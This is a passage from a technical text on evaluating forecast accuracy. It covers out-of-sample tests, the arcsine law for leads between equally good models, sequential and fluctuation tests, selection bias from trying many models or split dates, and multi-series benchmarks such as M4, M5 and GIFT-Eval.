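Campbell and Thompson (2008) replied to the original work in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, arguing that no sensible investor would have used some of the regressions' forecasts. In the early 1930s, for example, the estimated coefficient on the earnings–price ratio was negative, contrary to theory, and the regression predicted a negative equity premium. Campbell and Thompson set a coefficient to zero whenever it had the wrong sign, and a forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These restrictions never worsened the out-of-sample results and almost always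 improved them.

The gains were small but could matter to an investor. With both restrictions, a ratio based on ten years of average earnings had a monthly R² of 0.43 percent. By Campbell and Thompson's calculation, an investor could use it to raise the average monthly portfolio return by about a third, partly by taking more risk. One weakness is that they describe the expected sign as "estimated over the full sample", which includes data that a forecaster in 1930 would not have had. For the earnings and dividend ratios, however, theory gives the same sign without the later data.

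Campbell and Thompson plotted the cumulative R² instead of the cumulative difference. The R² curve falls when recent results are worse than the average so far, even if the model still beats the baseline. Suppose a model has an R² of 5 percent in the first half of a test and 1 percent in the second, with similar baseline errors in both. Its cumulative R² falls from 5 to 3 percent, but the cumulative difference keeps rising because the model beats the baseline throughout.

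In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their reply in the dispute, Campbell and Thompson found that a variable with a real and stable effect is quite likely to forecast poorly for an extended period.

### Why a long lead is weak evidence

A model with no real advantage can also stay ahead for most of a test. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the differences between them are independent and distributed symmetrically around zero. The probability that the curve stays above zero for the first k months is

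u(k) = (2k)! / [(k!)² × 4ᵏ],

which is 1/2 for one month, 3/8 for two, and close to 1/√(πk) for large k. The probability that B leads after exactly k of n months is u(k) × u(n − k). In a long test, B's share of the time in the lead, x, therefore has the density

1 / (π√(x(1 − x))).

This is lowest at one half and highest near 0 and 1, so an even split is the least likely outcome. Integrating the density gives the arcsine law:

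P(B leads for at most a share x of the test) = (2/π) arcsin √x.

For x = 0.2, the result is (2/π) × 0.464 = 0.295, which is the probability that A leads for at least 80 percent of the test. B has the same chance, so the probability that one model or the other leads for at least 80 percent of the test is 0.59. For at least 90 percent, the probability is 0.41.

The law is accurate even for short tests. When two equally good models are compared over 24 months, the probability that one of them leads after at least 20 of the 24 months is 0.58, and the probability that one leads after every month is 0.23. Such long leads occur because the curve has no tendency to move back toward zero. If it reaches 5 by chance, it is about as likely to reach 10 first as to return to 0.

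If the differences are independent and normal with a constant mean, the curve's end point and the standard deviation of the differences contain all the information in the data about that mean, so the time a model spends in the lead adds nothing. The shape of the curve can help check whether the mean was constant, but here too it is easy to see patterns in noise. In a long test of two equally good models, the largest rise between any two dates averages about 1.25 times the standard error of the whole sum. An analyst who picks the dates after seeing the curve can usually find a stretch that seems to favour either model.

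### Testing whether the better model changed

Real changes in forecasting performance do occur. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that both the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters underestimated US inflation between 1970 and 1980, then overestimated it for two decades. She therefore recommends local measures of accuracy over full-period averages. She also warns against relying on tests for changes in a model's coefficients, because such changes are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

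A changing advantage also affects the Diebold–Mariano test. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu) shows that when the expected loss difference varies over time but averages zero, the test's rate of false findings falls toward zero as the sample grows, instead of approaching 5 percent. The changing mean is counted as autocorrelation in the variance estimate, which makes the standard error too large, so the test can also miss real differences.

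Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed a fluctuation test that examines the advantage within a moving window. In terms of the cumulative curve, the steps are:

1. Choose a window of m months before looking at the results.
2. At each date, calculate the change in the curve over the last m months, C(t) − C(t − m).
3. Divide it by ω̂√m, where ω̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole test.
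4. Take the largest absolute value and compare it with a critical value that allows for the search over dates.

If the window covers half of a long test, the two-sided 5 percent critical value is about 2.8 instead of 1.96. For the ice-cream data, assuming independent differences, the standard error over a 12-month window is 1.2 × √12 = 4.2. The curve would have to move by about 11.6 within 12 months to reach the critical value, but it rose by only 6.0 in the first year. With 24 observations this is only a rough guide, because the critical value comes from large-sample theory. A shorter window can pick up a briefer advantage, but it is noisier and needs a higher critical value.

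The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at every date. A steady advantage can therefore produce a significant result, so the test does not by itself show that the ranking changed. Giacomini and Rossi's second test, the one-time reversal test, looks for either a constant advantage or a single permanent change in it. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) proposes testing directly for changes in the mean of the loss differences. In the simplest version, the analyst compares the means before and after each possible date and keeps the largest test statistic. Testing for a change in the mean is the better choice when the claim is that one model used to be better and now is not.

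### Checking the curve as results arrive

All of these tests assume that the analyst fixed the end of the test period in advance. A team that checks the curve every month may prefer to stop when its favourite is well ahead. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated early stopping with two equally good forecasters and 600 forecasts. They used a one-sided t-test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time. When the test could also stop at forecasts 150, 300 and 450, the rate rose to 12 percent.

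Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Four checks don't quadruple the false-positive rate, because they share much of their data, but with unlimited checking the rate reaches 100 percent. Teams can check repeatedly without noticing, for instance by trying a model on a small part of the data and continuing only if the results look promising. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, note the same restriction on classical tests of whether forecast probabilities match observed frequencies.

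Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each date. With 95 percent probability, all of the intervals are correct simultaneously, so the analyst can check as often as desired and stop at any time. For normal differences with a known standard deviation σ, the simplest version is

d̄ ± (σ/t) × √[(t + ρ) ln((t + ρ)/(α²ρ))],

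where α is 0.05 and d̄ is the mean difference after t months. The analyst sets ρ in advance to make the interval as narrow as possible at a chosen date. With σ = 1.2 and ρ = 2.9, which suits a test of about 24 months, the margins are as follows.

| Months | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±0.96 | ±1.59 |
| 12 | ±0.68 | ±1.07 |
| 24 | ±0.48 | ±0.74 |
| 48 | ±0.34 | ±0.53 |
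| 96 | ±0.24 | ±0.38 |

If the measured advantage stayed at 0.30, the ordinary interval would exclude zero after 62 months and the confidence sequence after 164. The extra 102 months are a long wait for a team that can choose an end date and keep to it.

In their main method, Choe and Ramdas replace σ with a running estimate of the variance. The differences don't have to be normal, independent or produced by a stable process, but they must have a known bound. Sales errors have no natural limit, so the ice-cream maker would have to either cap the losses before starting, which changes the loss, or use an approximate version of the method for unbounded losses. Either way, the interval covers the average expected advantage so far, not the advantage on the next date.

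Choe and Ramdas applied the method to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019, comparing probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by betting odds. Their loss was the squared difference between the probability and the result, coded as 1 or 0. The betting odds had a lower average loss, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the intervals excluded zero from about the 10,000th game onwards. The advantage is so small that its size is still uncertain by a factor of four after a decade of games.

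Henzi and Ziegel's alternative uses e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a bet. It applies to probability forecasts of events that either happen or don't. Suppose the ice-cream maker wants to know whether tomorrow will be hot, and A gives a probability of 30 percent while B gives 50 percent. The analyst starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that A is at least as good as B. With the squared loss and a moderate stake, a hot day multiplies the money by 1.75, and a day that isn't hot multiplies it by 0.5.

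If the true probability is 40 percent, A and B have the same expected loss, and the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1. If the true probability is lower, A is better and the bet loses money on average. The analyst places a new bet each day, choosing the stake before the outcome, and multiplies the daily multipliers together. If A is at least as good every day, the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore stop and reject the hypothesis that A is at least as good every day as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

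The method needs no assumptions about how the weather or the forecasts arise, but it had less power than the t-test in Henzi and Ziegel's simulations. The hypothesis is also so strict that a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days would make it false. Rejecting it therefore does not establish which forecaster is better overall. Choe and Ramdas constructed e-values for the average advantage, which users usually want to know. For rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, one comparison gave strong evidence against the strict hypothesis but not against equal or better average performance.

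Both methods work best for one-step-ahead forecasts, where each outcome is known before the next forecast. Henzi and Ziegel divide h-step-ahead forecasts into h groups so that the forecast periods within each group don't overlap. They then multiply the e-values within each group and average the products, which reduces power further. Choe and Ramdas describe constructing a confidence sequence for the average advantage at longer horizons as a challenging open problem.

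### A fixed fit for detecting a breakdown

A cumulative difference can stay level while both models get worse, so to check whether a single model has stopped working, the analyst has to look at that model's own losses over time. Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, argue that this check should use a model fitted once, even though refitting generally gives better forecasts after a change.

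Refitting makes a change in the series harder to detect because the model adapts to it. Suppose a model forecasts the mean of the past 84 months, and the true mean then jumps by Δ. If the model is fitted only once, before the jump, the expected squared error rises by Δ² and stays there. With a sliding window of 84 months, the estimate has moved 36/84 of the way to the new mean after 36 months, and the increase in expected squared error has shrunk to (48/84)²Δ² = 0.33Δ². With an expanding window, the increase is (84/120)²Δ² = 0.49Δ² at that point. A test for a change in the average loss can detect a lasting step more easily than a temporary rise.

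The problem can be worse for models that use past values of the series as inputs. When the training data include a large jump, the estimated coefficient on the last value moves towards one, and the model behaves much like persistence. It then makes one very large error when a jump occurs and small errors afterwards. In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, some tests with refitting became less likely to detect a change as it grew larger.

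Only two of their tests avoided this in every case they simulated, and both used a single fit. One of them, the double sup-Wald test, works as follows:

1. Choose a range of possible end dates for the training data, starting with the shortest period that is long enough to fit the model.
2. For each end date, fit the model once and calculate its losses on all later dates.
3. Find the date at which the mean of those losses changes most clearly, and save the test statistic.
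4. Take the largest statistic over all the end dates and compare it with the critical value for this double search.

The other test also includes the losses on the training data and allows for several changes. Perron and Yamamoto recommend this test first because it had the most power in most of their simulations. Their second recommendation is the double sup-Wald test.

A significant result alone doesn't justify replacing the model, because losses also rise when the series becomes noisier, and a new model may then do no better. If the firm refits every month, it should still compare candidates with monthly refits and use the single fit only for this check.

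### Errors of totals

The error of a forecast total is a different kind of sum. A firm that budgets for a whole year needs to know how far its forecast of annual sales will be off, which is

E = e(T+1) + e(T+2) + … + e(T+H)

for one path from origin T. The errors keep their signs and can cancel out, and the analyst applies the loss only after adding them. In the ice-cream test, the seasonal-naive forecast plus the average rise had errors of 0.375, 1.375, 0.375 and −0.625. The total was off by 1.5, while the absolute errors add up to 2.75. A model can thus be good at totals and poor at individual months, or the reverse.

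The monthly errors are correlated, so adding their variances does not give the variance of the total error. Suppose sales follow a random walk whose monthly shocks have a variance of 1, and a persistence model forecasts the next twelve months. The first shock enters all twelve errors, the second enters eleven, and so on. The variance of the total error is 12² + 11² + … + 1² = 650, so its standard deviation is 25.5. Treating the twelve errors as independent gives a variance of 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 and a standard deviation of 8.8, about a third of the correct value.

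To compare two models on annual totals, the analyst calculates each model's total error at each origin, applies the loss to both errors and subtracts one loss from the other. Each forecast path therefore counts as one observation. The M5 ranking for total sales, which changed considerably between two fortnights, also came from one path per entry. In a 36-month test, a cumulative curve built from non-overlapping years would have only three steps, too few to tell a trend from luck.

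## Choosing among many models and split dates

If an analyst tunes ten models, tries several test periods and reports the best result, the usual standard errors understate the role of luck, because their formulas treat the models and test period as fixed in advance.

### Why the best score is too good

A model's average test loss is its expected loss plus an error that depends on which months the test covers. For a single model, that error averages zero over all possible tests. Choosing the model with the lowest test loss favours models whose errors were negative, so the winner's test loss is, on average, lower than its expected loss.

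Suppose the ice-cream maker tests several models against a baseline over 24 months, and none of them is really better or worse than the baseline. As before, each average loss difference has a standard error of 0.245 thousand litres. If the differences are normally distributed, the model with the best score appears to beat the baseline by the following amounts on average.

| Models tried | Independent differences | Differences with a correlation of 0.5 |
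|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The right-hand column is more realistic because every difference contains the same baseline loss. Trying ten models with no advantage over the baseline yields an apparent gain of 0.27, nearly as large as model B's lead of 0.30 over model A in the earlier example. If all eleven forecasters are equally good and vary in the same way, the baseline has a 1 in 11 chance of coming first, so an analyst who reports the best of the ten models will announce an improvement 91 percent of the time.

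The bias is smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest, since that model would usually win without luck.

### Selecting first and testing once

The standard remedy is to combine the two layouts as described earlier, with rolling origins for the choice and the final block for the measurement. For the 120-month series, the steps are:

1. Set aside months 109 to 120. Write down the loss, the possible baselines and the result that would count as a success.
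2. Compare all the candidates from rolling origins within the first 108 months. At each refit, repeat every step that depends on the data, including the choice of input variables.
3. Choose the model with the lowest average loss and the strongest baseline, using only these 108 months.
4. Refit the chosen model on all 108 months.
5. Forecast the final block once with the model and the baseline, and report the result whatever it is.

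The winner's score in the second step is still too low, but its score on the final block is free of selection bias because that block was not used to choose the winner.

Choosing the input variables once, rather than again at every refit, can make a model with no skill appear to have some. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026), a paper about a free forecasting application, gives an example with 80 rows of data and 120 predictors of pure noise. Accuracy was measured by AUC, which is about 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination between two classes. Selecting the predictors once on all the training rows gave a cross-validated AUC of 0.77, while selecting them again within each fold gave 0.42.

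Diebold (2017) described theoretical work that explains why choosing forecasting models by their performance on held-back data is inefficient, whether the analyst uses one split or an expanding window. The same work showed that bagging, which fits a model to many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts, can recover much of the lost efficiency.

### How often validation finds the best model

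*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) measured how well validation errors rank models. The data were 3,111 series, mostly daily ones from the M4 competition, each split 70/30 as in the group's earlier experiments. The study used each of ten evaluation methods to choose a model for one-step forecasts from 50 candidates, which were different settings of eleven machine-learning algorithms.

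The methods picked the best of the 50 models for only 7 to 10 percent of the series, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. But in the median case, the chosen model's root mean squared error was only 0.28 to 0.58 percent above that of the best model. This probably overstates the real difference, because the researchers identified the "best" model by its error on the last 30 percent, so part of its lead is due to luck.

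A single final block was the worst method for choosing a model, with a median accuracy loss of 0.58 percent. The other nine methods average over several test periods, and their losses were between 0.28 and 0.35 percent. For the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the loss was 2.25 percent with the single block and 1.28 to 1.70 percent with the others. Even the shortest series had about 500 observations, so a business with 120 months of data should expect a larger loss of accuracy.

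The methods ranked differently than they had in the group's earlier work on estimating error. In that work, repeated holdout gave the most accurate estimates for non-stationary series and shuffled cross-validation gave the least accurate. For choosing a model, repeated holdout was among the weaker methods, and shuffled cross-validation did slightly better. Shuffled cross-validation may therefore be adequate for choosing a model even when its error estimate is too inaccurate to report.

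### How often a test declares a false success

Gogas measured how much the reporting rule matters by running the application on artificial series of 300 months, each with five predictors. In two of the four designs, the target was a random walk, so a model could beat persistence only by chance. In the other two, one predictor explained either 5 or 30 percent of the variance of the next monthly change.

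The application used the first 80 percent of each series for training and the last 60 months to test one-month-ahead forecasts from models fitted only once. It tuned ten models by expanding-window cross-validation. For each design, the table gives the percentage of 100 series in which the result met each rule's criterion for success.

| Rule | Random walk, unrelated stationary predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
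|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen model has a test R² of at least 0.5 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Best of ten on the test data beats persistence | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model chosen on the training data beats persistence | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Same, and the lead is significant | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |

The R² in the first row compares a model with the average of the test data. A random walk drifts far from its average, so almost any forecast close to the last value gets a high R². A high R² is therefore not evidence of forecasting skill here.

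Picking the best of ten models on the test data gave a false success in 32 percent of the random-walk series. That rate is well below the 91 percent in the ice-cream calculation because the models had to estimate coefficients that persistence does not need, which made them slightly worse than persistence.

Choosing the model on the training data removed the selection bias but still gave a false success in 21 to 25 percent of the series. A single model can also be lucky. The strictest rule therefore requires three things:

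- The analyst chooses the model and the baseline using only the training data. The baseline is either persistence or the training mean.
- The chosen model has a lower root mean squared error than the baseline on the test data.
- The Diebold–Mariano test gives a p-value below 0.05.

In automatic mode, the application labels a model useful only if it also has an error at least 10 percent below the baseline's and shows no strong sign of overfitting.

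The strict rule almost eliminated false successes, but it also missed most of the real ones. With the strong signal, an ideal model would lower the root mean squared error by 16 percent, yet the rule detected an improvement in only 36 of the 100 series. With the weak signal, it detected 5. Failing this rule with 60 test months is therefore poor evidence that a model is useless. Gogas developed the application and so had an interest in making its default rule look good, but the paper openly reports how many real improvements the rule missed.

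The same rules gave these results on 59 monthly series drawn at random from M4, with a median of 62 test months.

| Percentage of series | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test data beats the baseline | 78 | 83 | 85 | 68 |
| Model chosen on the training data beats the baseline | 69 | 69 | 61 | 36 |
| Same, and the lead is significant | 44 | 47 | 39 | 8 |
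| Chosen model is significantly worse | 5 | 7 | 8 | 17 |

At twelve months, choosing the winner on the test data nearly doubles the number of apparent successes. Some of that gap comes from poor choices during training rather than luck in the test, because cross-validation sometimes chose flexible models that failed when a trending series moved outside its earlier range. When Gogas made the models forecast the change in the series instead of its level, the chosen model beat the baseline in 41 percent of cases at twelve months and 86 percent at one month. The twelve-month significance results are also less reliable, because 62 months contain only about five separate twelve-month periods.

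Selecting a model on past data can go wrong, as it did for US unemployment. The test period ran from 2010 to 2025 and included the jump from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in April 2020. Cross-validation on the earlier data selected linear models at all four horizons, and they had test errors 9 to 35 percent higher than persistence. Gradient-boosted trees had a 19 percent lower error than persistence at twelve months. An analyst who chose the model on the test data would probably have reported this as a discovery, but one pandemic is too little evidence for that. It would be reasonable to test whether the advantage holds on new data.

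### Searching over the split date

The analyst also chooses the date on which the test begins, and a reader can rarely tell how many dates were tried. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how much trying multiple dates inflates the rate of false findings. They compared a small linear model with a larger one that contains it, refitting both with an expanding window.

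Let w be the share of the series before the split. The test statistic is the sum of the small model's squared errors minus the sum of the large model's, divided by the noise variance. If the large model has one useless extra coefficient and the noise variance is constant, the statistic in a long series behaves like

√(1 − w) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln w,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first term averages zero. The second is negative and measures the cost of estimating the useless coefficient. With the split in the middle, the large model loses by 0.69 noise variances on average. The correct critical value therefore depends on the split, and McCracken's tables allow for that. They don't allow for trying several splits and keeping the best one.

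Hansen and Timmermann simulated a search over every split between 10 and 90 percent of the series. The table gives the percentage of searches that found at least one significant result when the extra coefficients were useless.

| Nominal level | One extra coefficient | Five extra coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 38.0% |

Late splits inflated the false-positive rate the most. Searching only among split dates between 80 and 90 percent of the way through the sample raised the false-positive rate of a 5 percent test above 10 percent. The result can change considerably when the split moves from 80 to 90 percent because this discards half the test data, whereas moving it from 10 to 20 percent discards only a ninth.

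Early splits also gave the test more power to find a real effect. In a blog post on this result, Diebold concluded that a holdout comparison of such models loses a lot of power and brings no extra benefit, at least under the conditions that Hansen and Timmermann considered. Like the earlier objections to holdouts, this one concerns tests of coefficients, not a choice between models such as XGBoost and SARIMA. A firm making that choice also can't start the test so early that there is too little data to fit either model.

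An analyst who has tried many split dates can correct for the search by comparing the smallest p-value across them with a stricter threshold. If the larger model has one extra coefficient and the split dates range from 10 to 90 percent of the way through the sample, the smallest p-value must be below 0.013 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

This correction changed one of two results for monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The first predictor was the gap between the yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds. Test periods starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s gave p-values below 0.05 or 0.10, while earlier and later starts did not. The smallest p-value was 0.034, which is not significant after the correction, even at the 10 percent level. The second predictor was dividends relative to share prices. Its smallest p-value was below 0.001, which remained significant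 after the correction.

The simplest protection is to fix the split before fitting any model. If several dates are equally defensible, the analyst can plot the result for each and apply the corrected threshold to the smallest p-value.

### Searching over the fitting window

A search over split dates changes when the test starts, while a search over fitting windows changes how many past observations each fit uses. These searches are easy to confuse because many studies change both at once. With 200 observations and a sliding window of 40, forecasting can start after observation 40, which leaves 160 targets, while a window of 160 leaves 40. To learn which window gives better forecasts, the analyst should score every window on the same targets, as in run B of the earlier check on the 120-month series.

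Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, studied the usual practice, in which a longer fitting window makes the test period start later. They simulated series of 200 observations, ran tests at the 5 percent level with sliding windows, and kept the most significant result.

| Test | All windows from 30 to 170 | Five windows from 20 to 160 |
|---|---|---|
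| Two models, neither containing the other | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| A small model against a larger one containing it | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Whether forecast errors are predictable | 25.3% | 13.6% |

Each figure is the percentage of false positives. Trying five windows, which many analysts would consider a routine robustness check, raises the false-positive rate to more than twice the nominal rate.

Rossi and Inoue proposed two remedies. The maximum test uses the largest statistic over all windows and raises the critical value to allow for the search. If neither model contains the other and the windows are between 15 and 85 percent of the series, the two-sided 5 percent critical value is 2.75 instead of 1.96. The average test uses the mean of the absolute statistics, with a critical value of 1.74.

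The maximum test can also find an effect that one badly chosen window would miss. In one simulation, a predictor had an effect only during the first 80 of the 200 observations. The maximum test detected it 94 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a window of 40 and 21 percent for a window of 120. But the effect had ended long before the last observation, so detecting it would not help anyone choose a forecaster for the next month.

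Rossi and Inoue tested two economic models of exchange rates against persistence, using data from 1973 to 2008 and 17 combinations of model and country. A single window of 120 months gave 4 significant results. The maximum test gave 13, mostly because of short windows, while the average test again gave 4. The economic variables therefore seem to have had some predictive value at times, but the results don't identify a window that a forecaster could have known in advance would work. The tests also don't correct for looking at 17 combinations.

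### Three tests that allow for many models

White's Reality Check (2000), Hansen's superior predictive ability (SPA) test (2005), and the model confidence set of Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) all account for a search over models. They use every model's losses on the same test dates.

| | Reality Check | SPA test | Model confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | No model has a lower expected loss than the baseline | Same | All models still in the set have the same expected loss |
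| Statistic | Largest average advantage over the baseline, times √n | Largest average advantage divided by its standard error | In one common version, the largest standardised difference between two models |
| Output | One p-value | One p-value, often with lower and upper bounds | A set of models, with a p-value for each |

For the Reality Check, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. For each model, calculate the average advantage over the baseline. Take the largest and multiply it by √n, where n is the number of test dates.
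2. Build an artificial test period with a block bootstrap, as described earlier. Use the same dates for every model, so that months that were difficult for all of them remain so.
3. Recalculate each model's average advantage, subtract its original average, and again take the largest and multiply it by √n.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which the result is at least as large as the original one.

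Subtracting the original averages makes every model equal to the baseline on average, which is the hardest case to distinguish from a real success. As a result, adding one poor, erratic model can keep the test from detecting a good one. Suppose that over 60 months, model P beats the baseline by 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, while model Q is worse than the baseline by 1.00 with a standard error of 0.50. Tested alone, P has a p-value of about 0.001. When the two are tested together, Q's average after the subtraction exceeds 0.30 in about 27 percent of the artificial periods, which raises the p-value to about 0.27.

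Hansen's test avoids this in two ways. It divides by the standard error, which stops erratic models from dominating the maximum. It also leaves a model at its poor average if the model is more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors behind the baseline, a threshold of 1.68 for 60 months. Q is two standard errors behind, so it has almost no influence, and the p-value stays near 0.001.

The difference was just as clear in Gogas's simulations with 60 test months. The Reality Check never gave a significant result at the 5 percent level, even with the strong signal. The SPA test gave one in 43 percent of the strong-signal series and 9 percent of the weak-signal ones, slightly more than the strict rule did. The SPA test's false-positive rates were 1 and 5 percent. On the M4 series at one month ahead, the SPA test gave a significant result for 47 percent of series and the Reality Check for 20 percent.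 The SPA test is the better choice for a short test period. A significant result means only that at least one model beats the baseline, so the analyst still has to decide which one to use.

The model confidence set helps with that decision and needs no baseline. It starts with all the models and tests whether they have the same expected loss. If the test rejects equal expected loss, the analyst removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. At a 90 percent confidence level, the final set contains the best model with probability at least 90 percent when the test period is long.

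In a short test, the set often contains too many models to settle the choice. On the M4 series, the set contained an average of 4.6 of the ten models at one month ahead. For unemployment, it contained all ten at every horizon, even though some had much larger errors than others. A model is therefore in the set only because there is not enough data to rule it out.

Software for these tests also needs checking. When no model beats the baseline, the SPA p-value should be 1, but an early version of Gogas's application gave a value near 0. It therefore reported false successes in 22 and 32 percent of the random-walk series. Comparisons with other programs had not revealed the error because in every test case at least one model beat the baseline. Gogas found it only by simulating series with a known answer.

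All three procedures account only for the models that the analyst includes. Leaving out the failed models brings the selection bias back, and no bootstrap over test dates can correct for other targets or datasets that the analyst tried and dropped.

### How uncertain a rank is

A ranking gives each forecaster an exact position, even when their scores are almost the same. *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) describes a university course that produced such a ranking. Each Wednesday during one winter, 18 students forecast a German share index, the temperature and the wind speed, each at five horizons. For every target they gave five quantiles, which describe a range of possible outcomes.

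The students submitted their forecasts before the outcomes existed, so nobody could choose a favourable test period afterwards. Bracher and colleagues point out that even a rolling-origin evaluation can't fully reproduce this safeguard, because the analyst makes modelling decisions knowing how the whole series turned out.

The organisers averaged each student's loss for each combination of target and horizon, ranked the students on each of the 15 averages, and averaged the ranks. A student who never missed a week had 199 scored forecasts, but these came from only 14 weekly rounds for the share index and 13 for the weather. A surprising week could affect many forecasts at once, so the number of rounds is a better guide to the amount of evidence.

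Resampling the rounds shows how easily the ranks could have been different:

1. Draw 14 rounds at random, allowing repeats. Keep all the forecasts from a round together.
2. Recalculate every average loss and rank.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. For each forecaster, report the share of draws in first place and the range containing the middle 90 percent of the ranks.

If the organisers had ranked the 18 students together with a benchmark and the mean and median of the students' forecasts, they would have compared 21 forecasters. Suppose one is truly the best, the other 20 are equally good, and the errors in their average scores are independent and normal. If the best forecaster's advantage equals the standard error of an average score after 14 weeks, it has a 22 percent chance of finishing first at that point. After 56 weeks, the standard error is half as large and the chance rises to 55 percent.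 Drawing 10,000 artificial periods instead of 1,000 estimates these probabilities more precisely, but it does not add any weeks of data to the evaluation.

Resampling also favours the forecaster that happened to win, because it treats the observed scores as the true ones. If two forecasters are equally good, the one that finished ahead will lead in 75 percent of the resampled periods on average, when it should lead in 50 percent. The ranges of ranks are therefore a rough guide, and a forecaster that comes first in 60 percent of the resampled periods does not have a 60 percent chance of being the best.

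When the top models are this hard to tell apart, averaging their forecasts can be safer than choosing one. In the student challenge, the mean of all the forecasts performed about as well as the best individual students on all three targets, even though most students did worse than the benchmark on the share index.

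## Comparing forecasters across many series and datasets

Contests and public benchmarks often use even fewer test dates than the student challenge and compensate by scoring thousands of series. Adding series reduces only the effect of luck that differs from one series to the next.

### What more series can average away

Suppose the ice-cream maker supplies N shops and compares models A and B on forecasts for a single month. Each shop gives one loss difference with variance σ², and the differences for any two shops have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

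Var(d̄) = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks as the number of shops grows, but ρ stays. With σ = 1.2, as before, and a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard errors are:

| Shops | One month | 24 independent months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.078 |

An analyst who treated the 1,000 shops as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.038 for the single month, a tenth of the correct value. A lead of 0.30 would then have a t-statistic of 7.9 instead of 0.79. At this correlation, any number of shops in one month gives at most as much information as 1/ρ = 10 independent shops. A single shop with 24 months of data gives a smaller standard error than 1,000 shops with one month each.

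One month of data cannot reveal this. If a heatwave favours B everywhere, every difference shifts by the same amount, and the spread between shops reflects only (1 − ρ)σ². The shared shock then looks like a lasting advantage. The 1,000 shops show precisely which model was better that month, but not whether it would be better in other months.

When two models are compared on sales from many shops, correlation between the shops' sales matters only if it makes the differences between the two models' losses correlated too. A heatwave that raises both models' errors equally leaves those differences unchanged. Many series can therefore replace a long test when the two models react alike to shared events, or when the series come from unrelated fields or end in different years. They are a poor replacement if, for example, only one of the models uses weather forecasts.

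With enough test dates, the simplest remedy is to average the differences across all series at each date and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to those averages. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) develops tests that allow for both shared shocks and correlation over time. One application compares OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The 551 country-years in this sample cover only 19 years, and the shared shocks in that period include a global financial crisis.

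### How contests and benchmarks place their test windows

The best-known forecasting contests rely almost entirely on large numbers of series to compare methods. M3, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, used 3,003 series, and *The M4 Competition* compares 61 methods on 100,000. In both, the organisers withheld the end of each series and scored one forecast path per method for each series, up to 18 months ahead for monthly data. By the University of Nicosia's count, 95,000 of the M4 series were yearly, quarterly or monthly, so the weekly, daily and hourly series had little effect on the overall average.

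M5 also used a single test block, from 23 May to 19 June 2016 according to *TSPP* (2023), so a shock in those four weeks could affect every series. The weights made the results depend even more on the dates, because they came from sales in the validation window, the 28 days before the test (*Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding*, 2025).

Newer benchmarks use several origins where they can. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tests foundation models, which developers train once on a huge collection of series and then apply to new ones without fitting. It reserves the last 10 percent of each dataset for testing and divides that portion into non-overlapping windows, each as long as the horizon. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for the number of windows as 10 percent of the shortest series' length divided by the horizon, rounded up,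 with a maximum of 20.

These windows can cover very little calendar time. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists them for a year of weather data from Jena, Germany. At ten-minute intervals, the short-horizon test has 20 windows of 48 steps, so the result depends on 160 hours of weather, less than one week. The hourly version has 19 windows of 48 steps, which cover 38 days.

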